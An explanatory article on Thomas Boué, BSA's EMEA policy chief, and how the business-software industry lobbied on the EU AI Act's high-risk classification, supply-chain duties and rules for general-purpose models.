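# Thomas Boué and the software industry's positions on the EU AI Act

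## Who Thomas Boué is and whom he speaks for

Thomas Boué heads public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) at the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of companies that sell software mainly to other businesses. He works in Brussels, where he represents those companies to European Union lawmakers and officials. His work includes the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use. BSA backed that basic design, then spent years arguing over which uses the law should treat as high-risk, which company in the supply chain should carry the duties, how much work compliance should take, and when companies should have to comply.

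### Career

Boué studied law at the University of Lille II and took a trilingual master's in French, English, German and European law, taught jointly by Lille, Warwick and Saarland University. He also holds an MBA from the Europa-Institut in Saarbrücken. According to his BSA biography, *Thomas Boué*, he lobbied on trade, education and labour for the EU office of the Paris Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and ran seminars on EU affairs for small firms. He then became a consultant at Weber Shandwick, a communications firm, where he advised technology clients as well as European and American telecom operators.

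Boué joined BSA's Brussels office in May 2009 and now runs it as Vice President and Director General, Policy – EMEA. In a staff profile from about 2024, BSA's *Thomas Boué*, he says he worked on intellectual property for a long time, then on privacy, cybersecurity and AI. His official biography still lists security and privacy first and omits AI, while a more recent speaker's note, Atlassian's *Thomas Boué*, lists AI governance first.

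In the staff profile, Boué recalls that as his team and its list of issues grew, a mentor advised him to stop trying to master every detail and to know enough to represent members' views in any setting. That fits BSA's publications on the AI Act, where the article-by-article work often appears under a colleague's name.

### The association and its members

BSA has its headquarters in Washington. Microsoft created it in 1988, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Its name in older documents is "BSA | The Software Alliance". BSA (2025) now calls itself the global trade association of the enterprise software industry, which makes software for organisations rather than consumers.

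The fullest picture of the membership at the start of the AI Act debate comes from the paper that BSA sent to EU lawmakers in August 2021. It names 31 companies, among them Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, Workday, Adobe, Intel, Zoom and a software arm of Siemens. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta are not on the list, so "Big Tech", the usual label for the other side in this debate, fits BSA only in part. The association had 48 members by June 2024. In November 2025 it announced five more, including Amadeus, which makes software for the travel industry, and Avalara, which automates tax compliance. (A third, PTC, had already been on the 2021 list.)

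BSA spends far less on lobbying than its largest member, Microsoft. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) put BSA's yearly spending on lobbying the EU institutions at €500,000 and Microsoft's at €5.25 million. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, spent the same as BSA, while DigitalEurope, the biggest spender among the technology associations, spent €1.25 million. The whole sector then spent about €97 million a year. By October 2025 that had risen to €151 million, including €7 million from Microsoft, according to campaigners' figures reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025).

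Schyns ranked organisations by the number of meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded with them up to January 2023. Google came first with 28 and Microsoft third with 14, while BSA was not in the top ten. The ranking is incomplete because most members could choose whether to report a meeting.

More precise figures exist for Germany, where lobbyists must file accounts with parliament. BSA's entry in the register of the German Bundestag (2022), last updated in March 2026, names three people who lobby there: Boué, BSA's chief executive Victoria Espinel, and Aaron Cooper. Together with any support staff, they make up one and a half full-time posts and cost €130,000 to €140,000 for the year to September 2025. These figures cover only German lobbying and do not indicate the size of the Brussels team.

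According to the same entry, members' dues came to about €24.1 million that year. Microsoft was the only company to contribute more than a tenth of that, or over €2.4 million, which makes it the largest single contributor by an unknown margin. Schyns notes that critics have in the past accused BSA of acting on Microsoft's behalf and of targeting small firms to back Big Tech's cause. The dues don't show that Microsoft controls the association, since up to nine-tenths of the money may come from other members.

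### The AI Act in outline

The law sorts AI into four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second level, high-risk systems, carries the Act's main duties. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product (Annex I), as in robot-assisted surgery, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The third level, which includes chatbots, carries mainly transparency duties. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which carries few or no duties.

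Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. BSA usually calls the provider the "developer". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act's first draft called the deployer the "user".

The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then each drew up their own version. Much of their disagreement concerned general-purpose AI, which the Commission's draft had left out. Such AI can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts that the Council extended some high-risk requirements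 to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission. Parliament followed in June 2023 with separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which such products are built. The three institutions negotiated the final text in trilogues, the closed talks that end most EU lawmaking, and reached a deal in December 2023.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The AI Omnibus, an amendment proposed in November 2025 and in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It also added a ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of children, or of other people without their consent.

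### Why selling to businesses matters

The distinction between provider and deployer matters in nearly every sale BSA's members make. Their customers are banks, hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies, and when one of these buys an AI tool for its work, seller and buyer may both have duties under the Act. The distinction often makes little practical difference to a company that sells to consumers, because a private person using a chatbot at home is not a deployer. According to the 2021 paper, AI sold between businesses is often built to the customer's needs, and the customer is almost always the "user". When lawmakers move a duty from provider to deployer, they are therefore often moving it from a BSA member to its customer.

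That gives members a clear interest in sharing responsibility with customers, but not in passing all of it on, since a customer who fears the paperwork may not buy. Members' interests also differ. Microsoft supplies general-purpose tools that others build on. Workday sells software for managing staff, which brings it close to the employment uses in Annex III regardless of who made the underlying model. A position that suits both has to be fairly general, and BSA's most frequent one is to keep the law "risk-based". The German Bundestag's *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German register, records BSA as "a strong supporter of the risk-based approach" of the original proposal, urging lawmakers to preserve it in the final version. BSA filed that entry on 29 June 2024, after Parliament and Council had both adopted the final version, so it had evidently been using the wording for a while.

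### The 2019 statement

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission published a European strategy for AI in 2018 and in June of that year set up a High-Level Expert Group to advise it. EU policy still relied on voluntary ethics codes; *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter on the law, calls the later move to binding rules a "legal turn". The group issued ethical guidelines in April 2019 and recommendations on policy and investment two months later.

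BSA (2019), the earliest of Boué's statements on EU AI policy considered here, welcomed the recommendations on 26 June. The association endorsed a "risk-based and sectoral approach" to any future regulation, arguing that AI has too many uses to regulate them all the same way and that officials should judge each by its context and purpose. It also supported the group's request that the Commission first examine how far existing laws covered AI, as BSA had asked in a submission to the group.

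Boué's own quoted words address the narrower matter of data sharing. He warned that "excessively pervasive data-sharing requirements could be counterproductive". He reasoned that many AI tools were still in development and depended on sound data policy, so broad obligations to share data might hold back the software that the EU wanted to encourage. He gave no example or estimate of the cost, and he did not say how much sharing would be excessive. In a second quotation, he praised the group's work and named infrastructure, education in science and technology, and training for workers as the parts members liked.

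The data-sharing warning had little bearing on the final AI Act, because the EU put its main rules on access to industrial data into a separate law, the Data Act of 2023. The part of the statement that lasted, about regulating by risk and checking for overlap with existing law, was written in BSA's name.

### Who said what

That distinction between Boué's words and BSA's applies throughout the record. Two colleagues, Matteo Quattrocchi and Hadrien Valembois, made many of the association's other statements on the Act. The August 2021 paper, for instance, lists Quattrocchi, then a senior manager in the EMEA policy team, as its contact.

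Other texts come from coalitions. DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a joint statement from before the Act's adoption, objects to late additions on copyright, among other things, and carries BSA's name alongside those of other industry groups. In January 2025, BSA (2025) and seven other organisations complained of duplicative rules and rushed procedures. Because several associations had to agree on these texts, they are weaker evidence of BSA's priorities, and weaker still of Boué's own views.

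Boué speaks in his own name in a comment to the Economist on risks along the AI supply chain, which BSA (2024) reproduced, and in the blog posts that BSA lists as his. BSA issued several recent texts on the details of the Act as statements of the association. BSA (2025) covers guidance for the transparency rules, BSA (2026) covers the draft code that accompanies those rules, and BSA's *EU* (2026) covers the enforcement procedure.

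| Date | Subject | Whose statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Expert group's AI recommendations | BSA release quoting Boué |
| April 2021 | The Commission's proposal | Boué |
| August 2021 | Detailed changes to the draft Act | BSA paper; contact Quattrocchi |
| September 2022 | General-purpose AI | Joint letter led by BSA, as Schyns reports |
| Before adoption, undated | Technology neutrality, copyright | Joint statement published by DOT Europe |
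| June 2024 | Support for the risk-based approach | BSA entry in the German Bundestag register |
| November 2024 | Risks along the supply chain | Boué, reproduced by BSA |
| January 2025 | Overlapping rules and rushed procedures | BSA and seven other groups |
| October 2025 | The Commission's two AI strategies | Boué, blog post listed by BSA |
| October 2025 | Guidance on transparency | BSA |
| November 2025 | Simplification of EU digital rules | Boué, blog post listed by BSA |
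| February 2026 | Draft transparency code | BSA |
| April 2026 | Enforcement procedure | BSA |

In another post, Boué wrote that businesses would need "significant support" to comply with new EU rules and to work out how the rules for the digital single market interact and overlap. BSA's list gives no date for the post, but the list appears to run from newest to oldest and places it between an article of November 2016 and a manifesto addressed to Germany's next government. BSA's summary of the post does not mention AI. The post may well predate the Act, in which case Boué was concerned about overlapping rules before he and BSA raised that concern about the Act.

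## Which uses of AI should count as high-risk

Boué responded to the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed it. In a BSA statement (2021), he welcomed the focus on high-risk uses and on safeguards that would let people benefit from AI even where the risks were significant. He said BSA "has consistently advocated for" this approach, and the association's 2019 statement supports his claim. His only warning was against "drafting legislation in isolation". Because no one had yet written such rules for a technology still in development, he urged lawmakers to work with international partners. He also wanted companies and civil society to help draft and implement the rules.

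Boué did not name any uses that the Commission should add to or remove from its list. BSA did so four months later, in its August 2021 paper.

### Scenarios within a sector

In that paper, BSA argued that the Act should regulate "high-risk scenarios, and not sectors". Employment, for example, is a sector, and ranking job applicants is a scenario within it. BSA thought some entries in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, were broad enough to cover ordinary business services, and it singled out the entry on employment.

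BSA also wanted a narrower definition of AI. The 2021 draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning but also logic-based and statistical methods, which plenty of conventional software uses. Fourteen industry groups, including BSA and the European carmakers' association, later made the same point to Parliament. Mangin reports in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* that they asked for a definition that excluded "non-AI tools" and was in line with the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The final Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. That is close to what the groups requested, but so many of them asked that it is hard to credit BSA in particular.

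BSA's third request in the paper was that lawmakers apply the same scrutiny to the uses already listed in Annex III as Article 7(2) of the draft required the Commission to apply before adding new ones. BSA said that "a guiding criterion" should be whether a system may already have caused harm. This test keeps speculative fears off the list, but it can also delay protection. BSA's *Confronting Bias*, a framework for managing discrimination by AI, describes a system widely used in hospitals that put healthier white patients ahead of sicker minority patients because it treated past spending on care as a measure of need. Researchers discovered this in 2019, after patients had already been harmed.

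In the final Act, past harm is one of several factors. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses. BSA had asked for broad industry involvement in such reviews and for time to adapt whenever the list grew.

BSA returned to the subject on 20 September 2023, during the trilogues. It called for a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk use cases and a concept of high risk that offered flexibility and legal certainty, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023).

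### The call-routing example

BSA used call-routing software to show how broad the employment entry was. The 2021 draft listed "task allocation" as a high-risk use, with no exemption for harmless cases. Deciding which employee takes the next call is task allocation, so any AI that did this counted as high-risk, even if it only looked for a free line. BSA specifically cited "predictive behavioral routing", which it said posed no risk to health or fundamental rights.

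BSA was right about the wording, but its example, predictive behavioural routing, was awkward. This software uses data on how people behaved in earlier calls to predict which employee will deal best with a given caller. If it rates an employee who sells on commission poorly, that employee may receive fewer promising calls and earn less without learning why. BSA's paper did not consider the employee's side.

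Lawmakers narrowed the entry in the final Annex III to AI meant "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Whether task-allocation software counts as high-risk therefore now depends on what information it uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for consultation in May 2026, contains the fullest official interpretation of those words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

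Under the draft guidelines, software may assign work by availability, required qualification or distance from the job without becoming high-risk, but punctuality, responsiveness to customers and performance ratings count as personal traits or characteristics. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a law firm's system that scores junior lawyers on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, then distributes client work according to the score. Predictive behavioural routing distributes phone calls in much the same way.

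BSA could answer that a single call matters far less than a legal case. The European Commission does exclude minor decisions elsewhere in the employment entry, such as those about office space and lunch breaks. But it applies the task-allocation wording to "any individual task allocation" that relies on personal traits, because how an employer distributes work can affect pay and promotion over time.

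That leaves the exemptions in Article 6(3), which lawmakers added after 2021. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
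- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Of the four conditions for exemption, call routing most plausibly meets the one for narrow procedural tasks. The Commission takes this to cover work such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates, and it excludes systems that score or rank. A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Software that predicts how well a particular employee will handle a call does this. BSA's own example therefore remains high-risk, at least on the Commission's reading, while simpler call routing no longer counts as high-risk.

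| What the software does | Position under the final Act, on the Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|
| Sends the call to an available employee | Not high-risk |
| Sends the call to an employee with a required qualification | Not high-risk |
| Chooses an employee by ratings, response times or predicted performance | High-risk; profiling rules out an exemption |
| Infers the caller's emotions from their voice | Generally high-risk, under the entry on emotion recognition |
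| Classifies emergency calls | Generally high-risk, under the entry on emergency services |
| Indicates which official should assess a benefits application | Outside the entry on public benefits, because it does not judge eligibility |

### What the duties should require

BSA wanted the law to require a careful process instead of the fixed results the draft demanded. Its main example was Article 10, which required training data to be "free of errors and complete", something no one could guarantee for a dataset of millions of records. It raised the same objection to Article 14, which required human oversight that let the user "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. BSA also found the term "state of the art" unhelpful because experts disagree about which methods are best and the answers keep changing.

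These complaints reflected a broader objection to the Commission's decision to model the Act on product safety law. A manufacturer can test a machine's brakes before selling it, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends much more on who uses it and on whom, so BSA considered AI "much more akin to a service". BSA's *Confronting Bias* adds that there are at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Reducing bias against one group can also increase it for another. This is a good argument against a single fairness score for every system, but a weaker one against fixed requirements in general, since a regulator could still choose a suitable measure for, say, hiring tools and set a minimum.

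Lawmakers softened both provisions. The final Article 10 requires data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible", and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations.

Lawmakers also met BSA's request to limit the risk management duty in Article 9 to foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2021 version required a risk management system without specifying the risks, and BSA pointed out that these might include financial losses or delays in development.

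BSA "strongly" cautioned against letting authorities see source code at all, and complained that the draft did not explain how they would justify a request or how a company could challenge one. The final Act still lets authorities see the code, but only if they give reasons, need it to check that the system complies, and have already exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

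### Impact assessments

BSA supported some mandatory duties. On 8 June 2021, between Boué's statement and the August paper, it called on governments to require private companies to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI (BSA, 2021). An impact assessment is a documented review of whom a system might harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The same day, BSA published *Confronting Bias*, which contains more than 50 statements for companies to check as they design, develop and deploy a system. The press release quoted Espinel and a colleague, Christian Troncoso, but not Boué.

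BSA later testified about the framework before the US Congress and the European Parliament. *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), its slides for a Colorado task force, listed the mandatory impact assessments and risk management programmes in Colorado's AI law among the features BSA appreciated. Yet BSA's August 2021 paper to EU lawmakers did not repeat its call for impact assessments, although the Commission's draft did not require companies to carry them out.

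Article 9 of the final Act requires the provider to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, which closely resembles the method in BSA's *Confronting Bias*. However, BSA's framework deals only with bias, while Article 9 also covers risks to health, safety and all fundamental rights.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must notify the authorities of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen applicants is exempt. BSA's June 2021 proposal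 covered private companies' high-risk uses generally, so the association had asked for a broader duty than the EU adopted.

### Letting companies judge themselves

The Act largely lets providers judge whether a high-risk system meets the requirements and whether a system on the Annex III list is high-risk at all. The 2021 draft included only the first of these judgements, and for most Annex III uses it let providers check their own compliance without an outside inspector. BSA was "strongly supportive" of self-assessment because it lets providers deal with their obligations throughout design and development.

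Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They observed that almost no high-risk system would face independent assessment, that private standards bodies would settle many of the details, and that people affected by a system had no right to complain to an authority. The final Act added a right to complain but kept self-assessment for most Annex III uses.

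In 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, objected that the Article 6(3) exemptions would let companies decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They asked lawmakers to return to the original rule, under which every listed use was high-risk.

Lawmakers kept the exemptions but attached conditions. A provider that claims one must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The European Commission says providers must interpret the exemptions narrowly, and the law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that they could be narrower than many providers expect. These checks work best against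 companies that openly claim an exemption. If a company wrongly decides its product is not on the list, it won't register the product, and authorities may never learn of it.

BSA's reply is mostly about cost. In the Commission's 2025 consultation on its future guidelines, BSA (2025) warned that vague definitions could cause low-risk tools used by businesses across Europe to be classed as high-risk. It gave the example of cybersecurity software, which handles sensitive data without necessarily endangering anyone's rights. Valembois argued that "not every tool that supports business operations poses a high risk". This is a fair argument for exemptions, but it does not address the conflict of interest when the company that benefits from an exemption also decides whether it applies.

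*Confronting Bias* gives BSA a better defence of self-assessment. Bias can appear after a system goes into use, so a single outside inspection before launch would miss some of it. A provider's own check before launch would miss some too, so the argument supports repeated checks but doesn't show who should do them.

### The dispute over the guidelines

BSA's main request in July 2025 was to classify AI systems by their intended purpose. The European Commission adopted that principle in its draft guidelines of May 2026, but qualified it in two ways that BSA rejected.

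If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that the provider intends those uses too, especially where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service will not help if the marketing promotes it. In its July 2026 reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), filed by Valembois, BSA objected that this would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. It wanted contracts and acceptable-use policies to count, with examples of when they suffice.

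The other qualification concerns systems made of several parts. Suppose one component turns CVs into structured data and another ranks the candidates. The Act's recitals give structuring data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the first component could be exempt by itself. The draft guidelines remove that exemption if the combined system materially influences decisions about individuals. The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless.

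On 7 September 2026, BSA published a much harsher response, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*. BSA argued that a company could become subject to the duties for high-risk systems because a customer built the company's low-risk tool into something else, and that no provider of a general-purpose system can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use.

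BSA's claim about prevention overstates what the Commission proposed. Under the draft, providers would need to describe limits on use clearly and consistently across their materials, which is much easier than making misuse impossible. BSA has a stronger case against the words "reasonably foreseeable", because the Commission distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse but then treats foreseeability as a reason to infer intent. BSA also has a point about vagueness, since terms such as "genuinely separable" do little to help a software company decide where one system ends and another begins.

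BSA members made related complaints in *Happy Anniversary?* (2026), BSA's collection of comments for the Act's second anniversary. Poonam Singh of Asana, which makes work-management software, wanted classification to reflect what a company built a system to do, "not the one edge case a customer might invent for it". She also pointed to human oversight and to controls that let users audit and reverse what Asana's AI does. Bernardo Matos of Bentley Systems, which makes engineering software, distinguished tools that inform engineers from tools that run a road system or power grid by themselves.

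Both companies want human control to count against classifying a system as high-risk, but the draft guidelines give it little weight. According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person to the process. At most, human involvement can help show that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or only refines finished human work.

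The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. That would leave companies about eleven months before the postponed duties for Annex III systems begin to apply in December 2027.

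## Who should carry the duties when AI passes through several companies

Once a use of AI counts as high-risk, most of the resulting work falls on the provider. If one company designs, builds and sells a hiring tool, that company is clearly the provider. But if a customer builds the tool on another company's general-purpose model, either company could plausibly be the provider. BSA had proposed an answer to this question before the Commission proposed the law.

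### BSA's argument

On 10 September 2020, in comments on the Commission's early plans for AI legislation, Matteo Quattrocchi recommended on behalf of BSA "allocating the risk to the most appropriate entity" (BSA, 2020). He compared AI developers to processors and deployers to controllers under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the responsibility. A processor, such as an outside payroll service, handles the data on the controller's behalf. Three months later, BSA (2020) repeated the comparison and added that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to spot and reduce a harm before it happens.

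The comparison is generous to developers. A processor follows the controller's instructions, but the developer of a general-purpose model has usually chosen the training data and design before the customer is involved.

In its August 2021 paper, BSA made the argument in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. A duty should fall on the company that can best identify a risk and efficiently reduce it.
2. The developer of a general-purpose system often cannot know whether a customer will put it to a high-risk use, because the developer builds it before knowing its market and customers then adapt it.
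3. So whoever puts the system to a high-risk use should become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

The Commission had accepted the principle about the best-placed company in a 2020 White Paper, which BSA quoted. The claim about what developers can know is also fair, but it does not justify exempting them from all duties, because a developer that doesn't know its model will rank job applicants still knows how it trained the model. BSA came close to saying this itself when it wrote that the greatest responsibility should lie with whoever decides why and how a model is "trained and/or used". With a general-purpose model, one company decides the training and another the use, so this wording covers both.

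BSA's proposed amendment would have placed the provider's duties only on the customer. It would have extended Article 28 of the draft, which set out when another company takes over the provider's role. Anyone who "uses, trains or modifies" a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk would become the provider. That included companies that train an existing system further or build on a developer's tools through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. BSA also wanted the definition of "provider" to exclude suppliers of pre-trained models, data and software components.

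### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a supermarket chain licenses a general-purpose model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on ten years of its own hiring records, and uses it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, but the model's developer does not know the chain is doing it.

| | 2021 draft, as BSA read it | BSA's proposal | Final Act |
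|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the ranking tool | Unclear: the developer or the chain | The chain | The chain |
| Who manages the tool's risks, checks its data and designs human oversight | Whoever is the provider | The chain | The chain |
| What the model's developer must do | Possibly meet every high-risk requirement, or forbid such uses by contract | Nothing as a provider | Help the chain comply, unless it ruled out high-risk uses; also meet separate duties for general-purpose models |

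The articles of the 2021 draft left unclear whether a developer could become subject to the high-risk duties retroactively because of something a customer did after the sale. BSA feared that this could happen, although one of the draft's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, seemed to BSA to imply that the customer would be responsible. BSA wanted the articles themselves to settle the matter.

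According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, a company now becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule is close to BSA's amendment. If the chain licensed only a model and built its own system around it, the chain is already a provider under the ordinary definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* quotes. The chain is also the deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

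A developer whose system becomes high-risk in this way stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider comply. Since the AI Omnibus, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. The new provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and assistance the new provider needs.

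A developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. BSA and 14 other associations had asked for something similar in September 2023, when their *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* urged lawmakers to let developers "forbid high-risk uses or to limit liability for actions by third parties". If the supermarket chain ignores such a ban, it remains the provider and has to comply with less help. That may be fair to the chain, which broke its licence, but it is less fair to the applicants it ranks. The rule on written agreements has no matching exception, though it is hard to see what terms a developer would accept for a use it has forbidden.

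Fine-tuning might also make the chain the provider of a new general-purpose model, though Commission guidelines of July 2025 make that unlikely. A company takes on this role only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on one employer's hiring records would take far less.

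BSA opposed this kind of threshold while the guidelines were in draft. In a statement (BSA, 2025), Hadrien Valembois called it "arbitrary" and argued that a company adjusting a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model. Such a company almost certainly would not have them under the final threshold. BSA's point about uncertainty was stronger, because a customer may not know how much computing power the developer used. The Commission acknowledged this difficulty.

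If a personnel software company instead adapts the model and sells the ranking tool under its own name, and the supermarket chain only uses it, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A BSA member such as Workday could be in the software company's position, so BSA's principle can also move duties from members that make models to members that build on them.

BSA now treats companies in the middle as a separate group, "integrators". BSA (2025) argued in April that a company that builds a model into an application, without selling the model separately, should not count as the model's provider. BSA said such a company should still pass on relevant, non-sensitive information about its changes to the next company, and had written a template for doing so. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) uses the same division into developers, integrators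 and deployers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, counts fine-tuners as a fourth group. Even four groups may be too few, since CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex, and change more, than the roles set out in the Act.

### Faults that begin in training

The main objection to BSA's argument is that some faults arise before the customer gets the model. For example, the supermarket's model might have learned from internet text to rate people with career gaps lower, which would disadvantage many mothers. The chain could discover that something was wrong by comparing how the tool ranks men and women, but it could not inspect the original training data. It could only train the model further, correct the results or find another supplier. If a hundred employers used the same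 model, each would have to find the same fault. By BSA's own test, the developer is best placed to deal with this fault.

The researcher Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that without thorough assessment, security gaps and discriminatory biases in a model could spread into many applications. He added that leaving models to self-regulation would shift compliance costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public bodies that adapt their models.

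BSA and five other associations proposed a partial answer on 27 November 2023. Their *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* asked lawmakers to "formalize a mechanism" for providers of foundation models and deployers to share information, including what a model can do and where it falls short. That would help the supermarket chain, because it would know what to test if it were warned about career gaps. But the mechanism would not require anyone to repair the model. And a developer can only warn customers about faults it has looked for, so the mechanism works much better if the law also makes developers look for them.

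In a July 2026 letter to two US senators, BSA (2026) was more explicit than before about what developers know. It wrote that "developers have insight into model design and training", while deployers have insight into real-world use. This is a good reason to give developers duties concerning training. However, for the most advanced models, BSA accepted only narrow safety rules aimed at stopping models from helping with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks, which would not cover bias in hiring.

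### The 2023 fight over foundation models

EU governments had at first been close to BSA's view. Shortly after August 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Council's Slovenian presidency added an article to the draft under which duties would apply to general-purpose AI only when someone supplied or used it for a purpose the Act covered. The French presidency then proposed duties for any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. The Czech presidency went further and proposed the full set of high-risk duties for such systems.

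On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022) led a statement by ten associations urging lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. The associations warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of harm to open-source development. They had reason to worry about a test based on what a system might do, since almost any general-purpose system might be used for something high-risk. But their proposal would have left the developer of a widely used model with no duties under the Act unless it supplied or used the model for a regulated purpose itself.

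Parliament's June 2023 position, by contrast, placed duties on providers of foundation models regardless of the risk of their use. In response, BSA signed a September letter led by CCIA Europe, an association of large technology companies. The 15 groups that signed it wanted lawmakers to regulate general-purpose systems and foundation models only when used for high-risk purposes.

According to Taylor Wessing, negotiators seemed to be nearing a compromise on 24 October. Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for every foundation model, and the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful ones. A text from the Spanish presidency on 5 November would have required all developers of foundation models to document their models' abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The text included a version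 of the information-sharing that industry wanted, requiring developers that licensed a general-purpose system for risky uses to give customers what they needed to comply.

Four days later, at a meeting of a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had argued that such rules would make it harder for them to compete with American and Chinese rivals. The three governments proposed a code of conduct instead. On 19 November the Commission offered a softer text that kept two levels of duties, used computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk, and did not mention penalties.

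This text was under discussion when BSA and the five other associations published their November statement. They objected to classifying models as "highly capable" or "high impact" using criteria with no clear link to the risk of the systems companies build from those models. They also opposed new copyright duties.

Critics saw the campaign against model rules as an attempt to escape regulation. In a letter to the German government on 28 November, AI experts warned that dropping foundation models from the Act could make it "a historic failure". Bareis asked how a code could be mandatory without enforcement or penalties, and described corporate ethics principles as a proven "strategy for escaping legal regulation".

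His criticism fits the three governments better than it fits BSA. He named Meta, Alphabet, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, none of which appears on BSA's published lists of members. Neither joint letter proposed a voluntary code in place of the law, and BSA had accepted binding duties for high-risk uses from the start. The letters' proposals would still have spared model developers most of the duties that Parliament wanted. The letters don't show whether BSA's members meant to escape regulation or sincerely thought the customer was the right target, since companies with either motive could have signed them.

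### Boué's remark and the rules for models

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for models, which became Articles 51 to 55 of the Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

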